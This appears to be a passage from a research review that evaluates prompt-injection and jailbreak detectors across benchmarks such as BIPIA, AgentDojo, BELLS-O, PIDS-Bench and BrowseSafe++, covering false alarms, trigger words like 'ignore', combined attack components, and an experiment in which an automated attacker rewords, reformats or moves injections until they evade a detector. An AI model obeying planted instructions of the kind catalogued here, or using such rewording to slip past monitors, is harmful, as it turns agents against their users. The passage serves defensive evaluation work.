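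No detector type performed best on every test set, and the best type for a given test set depended on the measure. On new prompts from the training sources, RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.95, well above any result in the table. Some rankings are uncertain because the training set was small and the results varied between the three random splits. On the second test set, for example, DeBERTa's detection rate at 1% false positives had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

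Counting words worked best on the second set, which is surprising because the set's harmless half comes from NotInject, a collection that Li and Liu designed to contain words common in attacks. Akinrele and Gowda attribute the result to "dataset-specific regularities", meaning that the wording of the two halves happened to differ in other ways. When they added indicators for well-known attack phrases, macro-F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.62. The word-count detector also had the lowest macro-F1 on the first test set, at 0.50, so its success on the second probably reflects that set's composition rather than an ability to recognise injections.

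The second version of Protect AI's released detector was just as inconsistent. Its macro-F1 was 0.72 on Qualifire, close to the best result, but only 0.45 on the set that included NotInject, where it caught no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Data collection or too many combinations?

Each of these test sets changes the attacks, the harmless text and the format together. To find out which change matters, researchers need cases where only some of the three are new. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports such a case from tests of 15 released detectors on BIPIA and two benchmarks for AI agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench.

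PIGuard, the successor to InjecGuard, was the best of the 15 detectors on BIPIA. It caught 95.1% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 texts from BIPIA, including the surrounding emails, tables and code. None of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test were among them, so PIGuard could detect new attacks if they came in a familiar form.

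PIGuard did not handle familiar attacks in a new form nearly as well. Its training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. Liu inserted all 62 into product names in τ-bench, which simulates the databases of a shop and an airline. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the texts that contained an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those that contained one of the other nine. Nine instructions are too few to measure a small difference, but a big advantage from having trained on an instruction would probably have shown up.

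The best detector on both agent benchmarks came from Horizon-Labs, which trained it on documents and tool responses containing planted instructions. It caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo attacks and all of those in τ-bench, although Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the five training datasets that contain such injections. Training on similar forms of input seems to have mattered more than training on the same attacks. But this doesn't fully explain the results, since Sheltron, another detector trained on inputs for agents, caught 95.2% of the attacks in τ-bench and only 20.1% in AgentDojo.

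Tests on harmless text provide similar evidence. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors on extra harmless prompts that resembled attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts they had prepared in a similar way, but many false alarms remained on security-related text from public collections. Most of the difference came from how closely a text's structure resembled an attack's, while the collection it came from had a smaller, separate effect.

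Detectors can apparently learn a format from some attacks and use it to find others. PIGuard caught new attacks in BIPIA's format, and the Horizon-Labs detector caught new attacks in tool responses. Critics of sample-based detectors could object that formats multiply the number of combinations, since 10 goals, 20 methods and 15 formats make 3,000 combinations instead of 200. That would be a serious objection if a detector had to see every attack in every format, but these results suggest it doesn't. Covering the formats that an application actually receives is a much smaller job than covering every combination, and a developer can start by collecting the application's own harmless traffic.

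Poor transfer between datasets is therefore a weakness of detectors trained on attack examples, but this may be due more to how people collect the data than to the number of possible combinations of goal and method. The large rise in false alarms on Enron emails and the detectors' failure to catch familiar attacks in unfamiliar formats both suggest this. None of these studies kept the source and format fixed while withholding only pairings of goal and method, so they can't show how much new combinations add to the problem.

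## Combined attack methods and false alarms

Attackers can combine several methods in one text, as most entries in the email-assistant competition did. To measure how this affects a detector, researchers can keep the request fixed and change only the number of methods applied to it. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) reports the most direct public test of this kind.

### Attacks with one, two or more components

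BELLS-O compares 33 systems from 17 developers that screen a language model's inputs or outputs. None of the researchers works for a company that sells such a system. They ran 19 of the systems on jailbreaks and prompt injections. Five are dedicated detectors: PIGuard, two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, Protect AI's LLM Guard, and Lakera Guard, a commercial product. The other 14 are LLM judges, which are general language models given a one-line instruction to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was not.

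The combined attacks come from a program called the Behavior Elicitation Tool (BET), which has a library of 148 components. Of these, 73 change how a request is framed, for example by encoding it or setting it in a fictional world. The other 75 change how it is worded, for example by asking for a step-by-step answer or adding distracting text. The researchers used 843 configurations, each a single component, a pair, or a random set of three or more. They applied each configuration to ten harmful requests, each from a different harm category, and to one harmless request. Some configurations failed on some requests, which left 8,233 attacks and 836 harmless prompts.

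The table shows the median share of prompts that each group of systems flagged.

| Components | Dedicated detectors, attacks | Dedicated detectors, harmless | General models, attacks | General models, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 58.9% | 51.7% | 85.3% | 2.8% |
| Two | 64.1% | 58.4% | 88.6% | 5.6% |
| Three or more | 78.8% | 76.6% | 88.5% | 23.2% |

As components were added, the dedicated detectors' detection rate rose by 20 percentage points, though it should have fallen if combining methods helped attackers evade them. But the detectors also flagged more harmless prompts, and their false-positive rate rose by 25 points.

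Medians can hide differences between detectors, so it helps to subtract each one's false-positive rate from its detection rate. A detector that reacted only to the wrapping around a request would flag malicious and benign prompts at the same rate, so the difference would be zero.

| Detector | One component | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 7.6 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| LLM Guard | 7.2 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
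| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | −4.4 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| PIGuard | −2.1 | −3.3 | −0.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | −6.3 | −4.9 | −7.8 |

None of the five detectors separated harmful from harmless requests by more than eight points at any level, and two flagged the harmless requests more often than the harmful ones at every level. With three or more components, Lakera Guard flagged 99.9% of the attacks and 99.7% of the harmless prompts.

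The general models did much better. With three or more components, the difference ranged from 31 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 90 for GPT-5.4. All 14 did worse with three or more components than with two, mostly because they raised more false alarms. Some of those alarms came from the model provider's safety filter, since Waibl and colleagues counted a blocked prompt as a "harmful" verdict. Across the three jailbreak datasets with harmless prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate averaged 14.4% with these blocks and 3.5% without them.

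The results also give a hint about how components interact. Suppose a detector flags a text whenever at least one component in it sets the detector off. LLM Guard flagged 51.7% of the harmless prompts with one component, so it should flag about

1 − (1 − 0.517)² = 77%

of those with two randomly chosen components. It flagged 58.4%, and the other four detectors also fell short of the figures this rule predicts. Some components apparently mask others, unless the chosen pairs happen to favour components that detectors ignore. Knowing how a detector reacts to each method separately may therefore not be enough to predict how it reacts to two together.

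### Whether a wrapped harmless request is a false alarm

These results depend heavily on how the researchers labelled the prompts. They counted a harmless request inside an attack wrapper as harmless because they wanted to measure "harmful intent rather than adversarial form". This rule favoured the general models, which were instructed to look for harm. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to flag any explicit attempt to override a model's instructions, harmful or not. If someone plants text in a document to make an email assistant drop its instructions and write a poem, most developers would want the detector to flag it.

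About half of the components change only a prompt's wording, for example by asking for a step-by-step answer, which is not an attack. Counting every wrapped prompt as an attack would therefore be too generous to the detectors. The false positives in the tables would become correct detections, and the dedicated detectors would improve with every component. Lakera Guard flagged 88.3% of the harmless prompts with one component. Even if it was right to flag every prompt with a changed framing, it must also have flagged roughly three-quarters of those with only a change in wording.

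The other weakness is that all 836 harmless prompts contain the same sentence, which might be unusually likely to cause false alarms. Another jailbreak dataset in BELLS-O helps to check this. The researchers built it from 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and applied 13 techniques in nine groups, one technique at a time. PIGuard flagged 53.5% of the attacks and 52.3% of the harmless prompts, and LLM Guard flagged 55.7% and 56.6%. The two Prompt Guard models flagged far fewer of both, with less than five points between each model's two rates. Only Lakera Guard separated them well, flagging 85.7% of the attacks and 53.6% of the harmless prompts. The poor separation by the other four detectors was therefore not due only to the repeated sentence.

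Across technique groups in this dataset, the dedicated detectors' median detection rate ranged from 5.6% to 89.4%, and their median false-positive rate ranged from 1% to 82%. The two rates rose and fell together and never differed by more than 13 points. The detectors seem to have flagged text in some forms and not others, largely regardless of what it requested.

The BET figures are also less precise than 8,233 attacks would suggest, because the attacks are variations on ten requests. The researchers estimate that this multiplies the variance of a detection rate by about 53, so the attacks provide roughly as much information as 155 independent ones. They ran the test only once and did not check whether the attacks worked on any model. Randomly combined components might produce text that is easy to flag but too garbled for a model to follow.

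The attacks in this study are jailbreaks, but several of the detectors were built mainly for prompt injection. PIGuard did far better in the benchmark's separate test of injections. The study also doesn't withhold any combinations from training, so it can't show whether a detector does worse on new combinations than on familiar ones. It covers only a tiny part of the possible range, since 148 components can form 10,878 pairs, before counting larger sets. It does show that a high detection rate on combined attacks can be almost worthless if the detector reacts the same way to harmless text in the same form.

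### Trigger words

A single word can also cause over-defence. Protect AI's detector flagged Li and Liu's example "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" as an injection, with most of its attention on the word "ignore". Many injections tell a model to ignore its instructions, so the word is a useful clue in training data, but it also appears in harmless requests.

Li and Liu built NotInject to test for this. They first ranked words by how often they appear in attacks and in harmless text, and calculated the difference for each word *w*:

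Δ*r*(*w*) = *R*<sub>b</sub>(*w*) − *R*<sub>m</sub>(*w*)

Here *R*<sub>b</sub> is the word's rank in harmless text and *R*<sub>m</sub> its rank in attacks, with the most common word ranked first. A word that ranks 2,000th in harmless text and 50th in attacks has a difference of 1,950 and is probably a trigger word. A language model and then three people with security expertise removed words with no real connection to attacks, leaving 113 trigger words. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 339 harmless sentences. A third contain one trigger word, a third contain two, and a third contain three. The sentences cover everyday questions, programming, fiction and several languages, and the researchers checked them all by hand.

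Four openly available detectors, including Protect AI's and the first Prompt Guard, each let through fewer than 60% of the harmless sentences. Li and Liu compare this with 50% for random guessing, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%, so the score is only meaningful alongside the share of attacks detected. Lakera Guard and Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter for harmful content, did well on NotInject but missed more attacks.

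To reduce false alarms, PIGuard's developers gave it extra training on harmless texts that contain wrongly flagged tokens. They deliberately excluded NotInject from this training. PIGuard averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless text and NotInject, well ahead of the next-best open detector.

However, the NotInject test sentences closely resemble the extra training texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote both, and the developers asked it to include one, two or three suspicious words each time. A good score could mean that PIGuard no longer relies on trigger words, or only that it has learned to pass harmless sentences that GPT-4o-mini writes with them.

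PIGuard did worse on other harmless text. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 tasks in AgentDojo, with no attacker and no language model involved, and collected the 339 tool outputs. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs, including a short message confirming a password change, which it gave the highest possible score. A task can fail if the detector blocks any output the agent needs, and 59.8% of the tasks had at least one flagged output.

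A detector's false-alarm rate on one kind of text poorly predicts its rate on another. The second version of Protect AI's detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. Liu left deepset's detector, which classified 99.1% of deepset's own test prompts correctly, out of the comparison because it flagged every harmless passage from software documentation.

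But a detector trained on examples can avoid over-defence. The Horizon-Labs detector, which caught the most attacks on both agent benchmarks, flagged none of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 0.7% of τ-bench's.

### Harmless text about security

In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim studied over-defence in text about security and AI, where it is especially likely. They trained three detectors on 27,093 prompts and tested them on 3,918 others, keeping all paraphrases of a prompt in the same set. They then tested the detectors on 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Of these, 872 come from three public collections of requests and conversations, filtered for topics such as security and system prompts. The researchers wrote the other 600 in eight styles, including security lessons, technical documentation and fiction. Two people independently labelled a sample of 200 prompts, and in 199 cases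 they agreed on whether the prompt was harmless.

They also tested four released detectors at their default settings.

| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test | Public prompts flagged | Written prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained by the researchers** | | | |
| Word counts | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| **Released detectors** | | | |
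| Protect AI, second version | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

The DeBERTa detector flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the ordinary test, but 31.4% of the public prompts about security and AI. Its false-positive rate in a particular application depends on how often users discuss these subjects, so neither figure predicts it. The detector would wrongly flag a far larger share of harmless prompts to a security company's assistant than to a shop's.

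Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. Shire and Kim looked for a threshold that would keep F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging no more than 10% of the public prompts. They found none for any of their three detectors in any of five training runs. On average, the lowest false-positive rate DeBERTa could reach at that F1 was 22.6%. In one run, 32.1% of all the attack-like harmless prompts scored 0.9 or higher and 62.8% scored 0.1 or lower. Because most false alarms had such high scores, a threshold high enough to avoid them would also miss many attacks.

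The word-count detector's weights, which are easy to inspect, may partly explain the false alarms. Words such as "disregard", "guidelines", "system" and "hidden" counted strongly towards an attack. Terms like those used to override instructions appeared in 22.7% of the harmless public prompts. The detector gave a score of 0.85 to a user's request for help writing a system prompt that would resist manipulation. Hand-written rules had the same weakness to a greater degree, flagging 22.9% of the attack-like harmless prompts but only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test.

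Changing the form of a harmless request also made a false alarm more likely, as in BELLS-O. Shire and Kim changed the form of 333 of the harmless prompts in three ways. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% when the prompts were inside JSON (a common data format), 79.6% when other text surrounded them, and 91.8% when they had an official-looking opening. It had flagged 38.3% of the full set in its original form.

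Retraining with 419 extra harmless prompts cut DeBERTa's false-positive rate from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts the researchers had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. DistilBERT's rate fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the researchers' prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public ones. Using 100, 200 or 300 extra prompts instead of 419 made no clear difference to the rates on the public prompts.

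This result supports the suspicion about NotInject. A developer can remove false alarms on one style of harmless text while barely reducing false alarms on other styles. The result does not show that harmless examples are useless, because Shire and Kim did not try adding prompts like the public ones.

### False alarms in a million documents

A false-positive rate well below 1% can still produce far more false alarms than correct detections. For example, if a company scans a million documents, 100 of which contain an injection, a detector that catches 92% of attacks and flags 0.3% of harmless documents would produce 92 correct detections and about 3,000 false alarms.

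| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| Harmless documents | about 3,000 | about 996,900 | 999,900 |

Only about 3% of the flagged documents contain an attack. In general, if attacks make up a share π of the documents, the detection rate is *d* and the false-positive rate is *f*, then

precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

When π is very small, reducing *f* improves precision much more than raising *d* does. A perfect detection rate would catch only eight more attacks and leave precision at about 3%, while halving the false-positive rate would nearly double precision. For half its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless documents.

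Shire and Kim did a similar calculation for their own detectors. If one in every 1,000 texts were an attack, ten times the rate in this example, precision would be 7.0% for DeBERTa and 3.8% for DistilBERT, even though both had F1 scores above 0.98 on the ordinary test.

The rates in the example are close to those that Waibl and colleagues measured for PIGuard on two public injection datasets. They estimated its false-positive rate from 1,766 harmless prompts, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.1% to 0.5%, or 1,000 to 5,000 false alarms per million documents. Measuring very low rates takes a lot of harmless text. A researcher who saw no false alarms would need about 33,000 harmless texts to be reasonably sure that the true rate was below one in 11,000.

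The interval also applies only to text like that in those two datasets. If PIGuard flagged the company's documents at the same rate as AgentDojo's tool outputs, it would flag about 295,000 of them.

How much 3,000 false alarms would cost depends on what happens to a flagged document. If someone spends two minutes checking each one, the work would take about 100 hours. If the system silently discards them, users lose 0.3% of their harmless documents, which may be tolerable for a search tool but not for an assistant that handles invoices. The problem grows when one task requires many documents. An agent that reads 20 harmless documents would have at least one of them blocked in about

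1 − 0.997²⁰ = 5.8%

of its tasks, if the errors were independent.

### Coverage at a fixed false-positive rate

A detector that flags every text catches every combination of goals and methods. Coverage, the share of goals, methods or combinations on which a detector works, therefore means little without a limit on false alarms.

In BELLS-O, the dedicated detectors cover three of the nine technique groups, if a group counts as covered when their median detection rate is above 50%. But the median false-positive rate in those three groups is at least 43%, so the detectors would cover none if coverage also required a false-positive rate that a developer might accept.

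The limit also has a large effect on an individual detector. Jacob and colleagues report that their best PromptShield detector caught 94.8% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate but 65.3% at 0.1%. The first version of Prompt Guard caught only 9.4% at the stricter limit. Applied to the same million documents, PromptShield's two results would look like this:

| False-positive rate | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of flags that are attacks |
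|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 65 | about 1,000 | 6.1% |

Neither a 1% nor a 0.1% false-alarm rate is clearly better. A developer who can ask users to confirm suspicious actions might prefer 1%, while one who has to block documents outright might prefer 0.1%. But comparing one detector at 1% with another at 0.1% would give very little evidence of which is better at recognising attacks.

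A fair test of coverage also needs the same threshold for every combination. In use, the attacker's method is unknown, so the detector can't switch to the threshold that works best for that method. Setting a separate threshold for each method in a test will therefore overstate what the detector can do. The developer has to choose the threshold before testing, using harmless text like the application's own.

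Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa model five times on the same data, changing only the random starting conditions. The threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five runs. A developer who retrains a detector to cover a new attack therefore can't assume that the old threshold still gives the same false-positive rate, and has to measure that rate again on harmless text.

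## Coverage across attack goals and risk categories

A detector can stay within a developer's limit on false alarms and still miss most attacks of a particular kind. Researchers look for such gaps by splitting results by risk category. They use "risk category" in two senses, though, and a detector's results under one sense poorly predict its results under the other.

### Two meanings of "risk category"

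In research on prompt injection, a risk category is usually the purpose of an attack, such as stealing data, taking an unauthorised action or disrupting a task. In research on content filters, it is the topic of the harmful material, such as weapons, self-harm or privacy.

An injected order to email a user's meeting notes to a stranger is data theft, but a filter that looks for harmful topics has no basis for blocking it because the topic is harmless. A user who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent raises a harmful topic but injects nothing. The word "privacy" can also refer to different risks. In BELLS-O, it covers requests for help with stalking people or publishing their personal details, whereas an injection that steals private data usually takes it from the person using the assistant.

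Waibl and colleagues sort requests by topic. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts injections by purpose. Fomin uses broad attack types that mix several criteria. Extracting hidden information is a goal, indirect injection is a way to deliver an attack, and jailbreaks differ from plain harmful requests mainly in method.

### Detection by type of attack

Fomin ran Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 on the same collection as the Llama probe. The probe's figures come from leave-one-dataset-out tests with a threshold of 0.5.

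| Type of attack | Datasets | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | AdvBench, HarmBench | 36.7% | 97.4% | 69.7% |
| Jailbreaks | WildJailbreak, Yanismiraoui | 48.5% | 28.9% | 71.2% |
| Indirect injection | BIPIA, LLMail-Inject | 37.3% | 27.4% | 66.7% |
| Injection in tool responses | InjecAgent | Not tested | Not tested | 99.2% |
| Extraction | Mosscap | 100% | 15.2% | 79.2% |
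| Mixed | Four datasets | 54.5% | 38.8% | 83.3% |
| *Harmless text flagged* | Five datasets | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% |

Some of the differences come from what each detector is designed to catch. Llama Guard 3 screens for harmful content, so it catches nearly all the plain harmful requests but few of the injections. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to flag attempts to override instructions, which a plain harmful request doesn't contain. Neither can process the tool descriptions in InjecAgent, so Fomin left both detectors out of that test.

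Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on extraction is based entirely on about 10,000 attempts from Mosscap, which repeat one instruction to guard a password. Fomin joined that instruction to the user's message before passing the text to the detector. Protect AI's second detector and one from deepset also caught 100% of these attacks, although Protect AI's caught only 8.0% of the indirect injections. All three detectors may be reacting to the repeated instruction, but Mosscap can't be used to check this because it has no harmless messages.

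The Mosscap dataset also raises Prompt Guard 2's average detection rate substantially. The detector caught about 55% of the attacks across harmful requests, jailbreaks, indirect injections and extraction attempts, but about 38% without Mosscap.

Other categories have the opposite problem of combining datasets with very different results. The probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. It was right on 78.6% of WildJailbreak and 55.8% of Yanismiraoui, a multilingual collection. Fomin found more variation within categories than between them, and attributed much of it to formatting, style and structure. A new dataset of jailbreaks could easily give a result far from 71.2%.

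Detection rates by category also depend on how researchers define the categories. InjecAgent's attacks, 99.2% of which the probe detects, have their own category, but they are also indirect injections, and Fomin groups them that way elsewhere in the paper. Combining these 1,054 attacks with the roughly 24,300 from BIPIA and LLMail-Inject would remove the 99.2% category and raise the probe's detection rate for indirect injection by only about one point, to 68%.

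The probe's weakest category changes with the threshold. When Fomin raised the threshold until the probe flagged only 0.4% of harmless text, the same rate as Prompt Guard 2, detection fell to 45.8% for harmful requests, 24.3% for injections in tool responses, 20.5% for indirect injection, 20.4% for jailbreaks and 11.5% for extraction, which had been among the best-covered categories. At this false-positive rate, Prompt Guard 2 detects more jailbreaks and indirect injections than the probe, although its figures in the table are lower than the probe's.

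### The goals of injections on websites

Chen and colleagues at the AI search company Perplexity and two universities built a collection that labels the goal of every injection. They selected about 1.15 million web pages from those that a browser agent had read for its users between September 2025 and September 2026. An existing classifier had flagged some of these pages, and the rest were a sample of pages that matched one of 25 text patterns.

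Three language models then checked each page twice for an injection, and the researchers kept the page if at least four of the six results were positive. They left the injection unchanged, rewrote the rest of the page to protect privacy, and made a second copy without the injection. After further checks, they had 32,187 pairs of pages from live websites. They added 6,488 pairs based on injections from an earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe.

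Each pair has separate labels for the attacker's goal, the risk category, the attack type, the injection's position on the page and how openly it is worded. The pairs are spread very unevenly across goals.

| Goal | Attacked pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | 16,707 | 43.2% |
| Task disruption | 12,995 | 33.6% |
| Data theft | 6,887 | 17.8% |
| Misinformation | 1,209 | 3.1% |
| Lasting change to the agent's state | 734 | 1.9% |
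| Propagation | 143 | 0.4% |

The risk categories are even less balanced. "Manipulative AI use" accounts for 28,103 pages, or 73%. Data theft accounts for 7,198 and threats to the browser's integrity for 2,531. Spam and harmful or illegal content have just over 400 each.

A detector could miss every propagation attack and still have a detection rate of 99.6% if it caught everything else. Reporting propagation separately would reveal the failure, but the measured rate would be imprecise. Chen and colleagues put 9,175 of the 38,675 pairs in their test set. If they split the propagation pages in the same proportion, the test set has about 34 of them. A detector that caught 31 of those would have a detection rate of 91%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 77% to 97%.

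The counts also depend on how researchers find injections. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on public web pages aimed to steal data. BrowseSafe++ has a far higher share, though some of those attacks come from the earlier benchmark. A browser agent also reads emails and shared documents, which a crawl of the public web would mostly miss. Neither collection includes injections that the search phrases or the classifier missed, so a goal that attackers usually disguise well would look rarer than it is.

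### New combinations over a year

Chen and colleagues recorded when each live injection appeared, so we can see how quickly new combinations turn up. They define a combination as an attack type, a position on the page and a goal. With 24 types, 18 positions and six goals, 2,592 combinations are possible, and 614 of them occurred among 30,552 distinct injections.

| Period | Distinct injections | New combinations | New combinations per 1,000 injections |
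|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 202 | 128 |
| October–December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 | 21 |
| January–March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 | 10 |
| April–June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 | 10 |
| July–21 September 2026 | 3,761 | 19 | 5 |

The last column shows that new combinations became less frequent. After the first four months, 15,479 further injections added only 133 combinations, few enough that a developer could plausibly write examples for them. Chen and colleagues correctly emphasise that every quarter brought combinations they had not seen before, so a benchmark collected at one time would miss later ones. But the total can only rise, and a larger sample will turn up rare combinations even if attackers have changed nothing.

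The categories are fairly coarse, so two different disguises can count as the same combination. They also overlap. One attack type, system prompt theft, is really a goal, so pairing it with propagation or misinformation would make little sense. Many of the 2,592 combinations may therefore be impossible. Language models helped label the data, so a few of the rare combinations may be labelling errors.

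The new combinations matter only if a detector trained on the earlier ones misses them. Because the injections are dated, researchers could test this directly by training a detector on those from 2025 and comparing its results on familiar and new combinations from 2026. Chen and colleagues suggest testing detectors on attacks from after a cutoff date but do not report such a test.

### A detector trained on matched pages

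Chen and colleagues used 29,500 of the pairs to train a text detector with 0.8 billion parameters, called BrowseSafe-Guard. An attacked page *x*⁺ and its clean copy *x*⁻ have the same topic, layout and source, so the detector can't tell them apart by learning what kind of page usually contains an attack. For each pair, training minimises

½[*B*(*f*(*x*⁺), 1) + *B*(*f*(*x*⁻), 0)] + λ log(1 + exp(*m* − *f*(*x*⁺) + *f*(*x*⁻)))

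Here *f* is the detector's score before conversion to a probability, and *B* is the cross-entropy loss for a given score and label. The last term is large when the attacked page does not score clearly higher than its clean copy. The margin *m* sets how much higher the attacked page should score, and λ sets the term's weight.

The researchers tested the detector on three versions of each page: the HTML code, a simplified text format called Markdown, and the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that screen readers use. Half the test pages contain attacks, so the detection rates below can be calculated from the F1 scores and false-positive rates that Chen and colleagues report.

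| Version of the page | Detection | False positives | Detection, stricter threshold | False positives, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 97.9% | 1.35% | 97.2% | 0.83% |
| Markdown | 93.8% | 7.40% | 83.5% | 0.88% |
| Accessibility tree | 91.9% | 5.77% | 83.5% | 1.24% |

These are strong results for a small detector, especially because the clean pages closely match the attacked ones. But the researchers don't report detection rates by goal or risk category, so the rates for rare goals could be much lower than the average. All 24 attack types, 18 positions and 12 kinds of website also appear in both the training and test pages, so the test includes no new ones.

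Chen and colleagues report that changing the version of the page affects some methods more than others. In the Markdown version, detection fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for attacks that claim to set the user's preferences, advertise a tool or assign the model a new role. It fell by only four points for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions. Every version contained the full injection, so the detectors missed text that was in their input.

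### How goals affect an attacker's success

Another experiment gives some evidence about goals. Chen and colleagues placed BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and gave the agent 1,024 tasks, each with an injection from the benchmark. If an injection failed, a program used the agent's response to rewrite it, for up to 64 attempts in total. The program could change the injection's wording, format and position, but not the attacker's goal.

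| Attacks that succeeded | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Within 64 attempts, goal of changing only the agent's answer | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Within 64 attempts, goal of changing files, messages or other stored data | 82.1% | 66.7% |

The detector reduced the success rate by about 15 points for attacks that aim to change stored data and by about seven for those that aim only to change the answer. An average over both would hide this difference. The figures measure whether the whole attack worked, so they don't show whether the detector recognised one kind of goal more often than the other. Attacks on stored data may be harder to carry out after the program has reworded them to get past the detector.

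The experiment is more informative about how easily attackers can switch methods. BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, yet 848 of the 862 successful attacks were on pages it let through. The average number of attempts, counting each failure as 64 attempts, rose from 9.7 to 17.0. Since the goals stayed fixed, the attacker got past the detector just by rewording, reformatting or moving the injection.

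This supports the critics' premise that attackers can adapt easily, with two reservations. The program received detailed feedback from a test copy of the agent, which a real attacker may not have. And the researchers didn't update the detector, so the results don't show whether retraining it on successful attacks would make later attacks harder. The detector also flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and using it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 97.9% to 91.2%.

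### Harmful content by topic

Waibl and colleagues give a fuller breakdown, but by topic of harm. They wrote or collected 100 plain harmful requests on each of 11 topics and ran 24 systems on them. Most are content filters or general language models, and only Lakera Guard is a dedicated injection detector. They separately tested how 23 systems classified harmful answers on ten of the topics.

Across the two tests, the researchers also found 30 blind spots, which they define as topics where a system's detection rate is at least 20 percentage points below its overall rate.

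| Topic | Mean detection, requests | Mean detection, answers | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, plagiarism, false credentials and spam | 65.7% | 71.5% | 12 |
| Hate speech | 73.3% | Not tested | 2 |
| Scams and manipulation | 74.4% | 77.9% | 7 |
| Privacy | 76.1% | 88.8% | 3 |
| Self-harm | 77.6% | 86.4% | 3 |
| Cyberattacks | 85.9% | 89.9% | 1 |
| Sexual content | 86.5% | 85.6% | 1 |
| Other illegal activities | 86.9% | 90.8% | 1 |
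| Physical harm | 90.1% | 95.3% | 0 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 90.5% | 93.4% | 0 |
| Harm to minors | 90.6% | 92.5% | 0 |

A detector with a high overall detection rate can still miss many examples on particular topics. GPT-5.2 caught 89.5% of the harmful requests but only 64.4% of the hate speech and 66.6% of the requests about self-harm. Lakera Guard caught 93.9% of the harmful answers but only 70.0% of those about cheating and similar misconduct. Each topic has only about 100 examples, so a gap close to 20 points may be partly due to chance.

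Other systems perform much more evenly across categories. PolyGuard-Qwen, a content filter for 17 languages, caught 92.9% of the harmful requests overall, ranging from 81.4% on cheating and similar misconduct to 99.0% on sexual content and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier trained on examples can therefore cover many topics without a large gap in detection rates, at least when the requests are plain.

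The definition of a blind spot also misses some serious failures. ShieldGemma, a small filter from Google, caught none of the requests about privacy or cyberattacks. It still counts as having no blind spots because its overall detection rate was only 18.3%, and no topic can be 20 percentage points below that.

Some gaps may exist because a filter was designed to catch only certain harms. Microsoft's filter caught at least 90% of the requests involving hate speech, sexual content or self-harm, but only 13% of those about privacy and 7% of those about cyberattacks. It probably targets a narrower range of harms than the benchmark. The many blind spots for cheating, plagiarism and spam may have a similar explanation, since a company could reasonably decide not to block a request for help taking credit for a colleague's work.

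Seven of the 30 blind spots belong to general language models that Waibl and colleagues simply asked whether a text was harmful, so training on examples is not the only cause. The breakdown is also only indirect evidence about prompt injection, because the requests are undisguised and injections often have harmless topics.

### Gaps that category averages hide

Detection rates reported separately for each goal and each method can still hide a serious gap. Suppose a test covers 10 goals and 20 methods, with the same number of attacks for each of the 200 pairings. A detector catches 95% of the attacks in 199 pairings and none in the last. Its overall detection rate is 94.5%. The rate is 90.3% for the affected goal and 85.5% for the affected method, because the other pairings raise both averages. These figures don't show that one pairing always evades the detector, and an attacker who finds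 that pairing can keep using it.

To find such gaps, researchers need to report results separately for every pairing of technique and topic. Waibl and colleagues have most of the data for this. Their jailbreak dataset covers nine groups of techniques and ten topics, or 90 pairings, most of which contain 60 or 70 requests. But their breakdown by technique combines all the topics, and their breakdown by topic uses only plain requests. Their tests of combined methods cover many more techniques but use only one request per topic.

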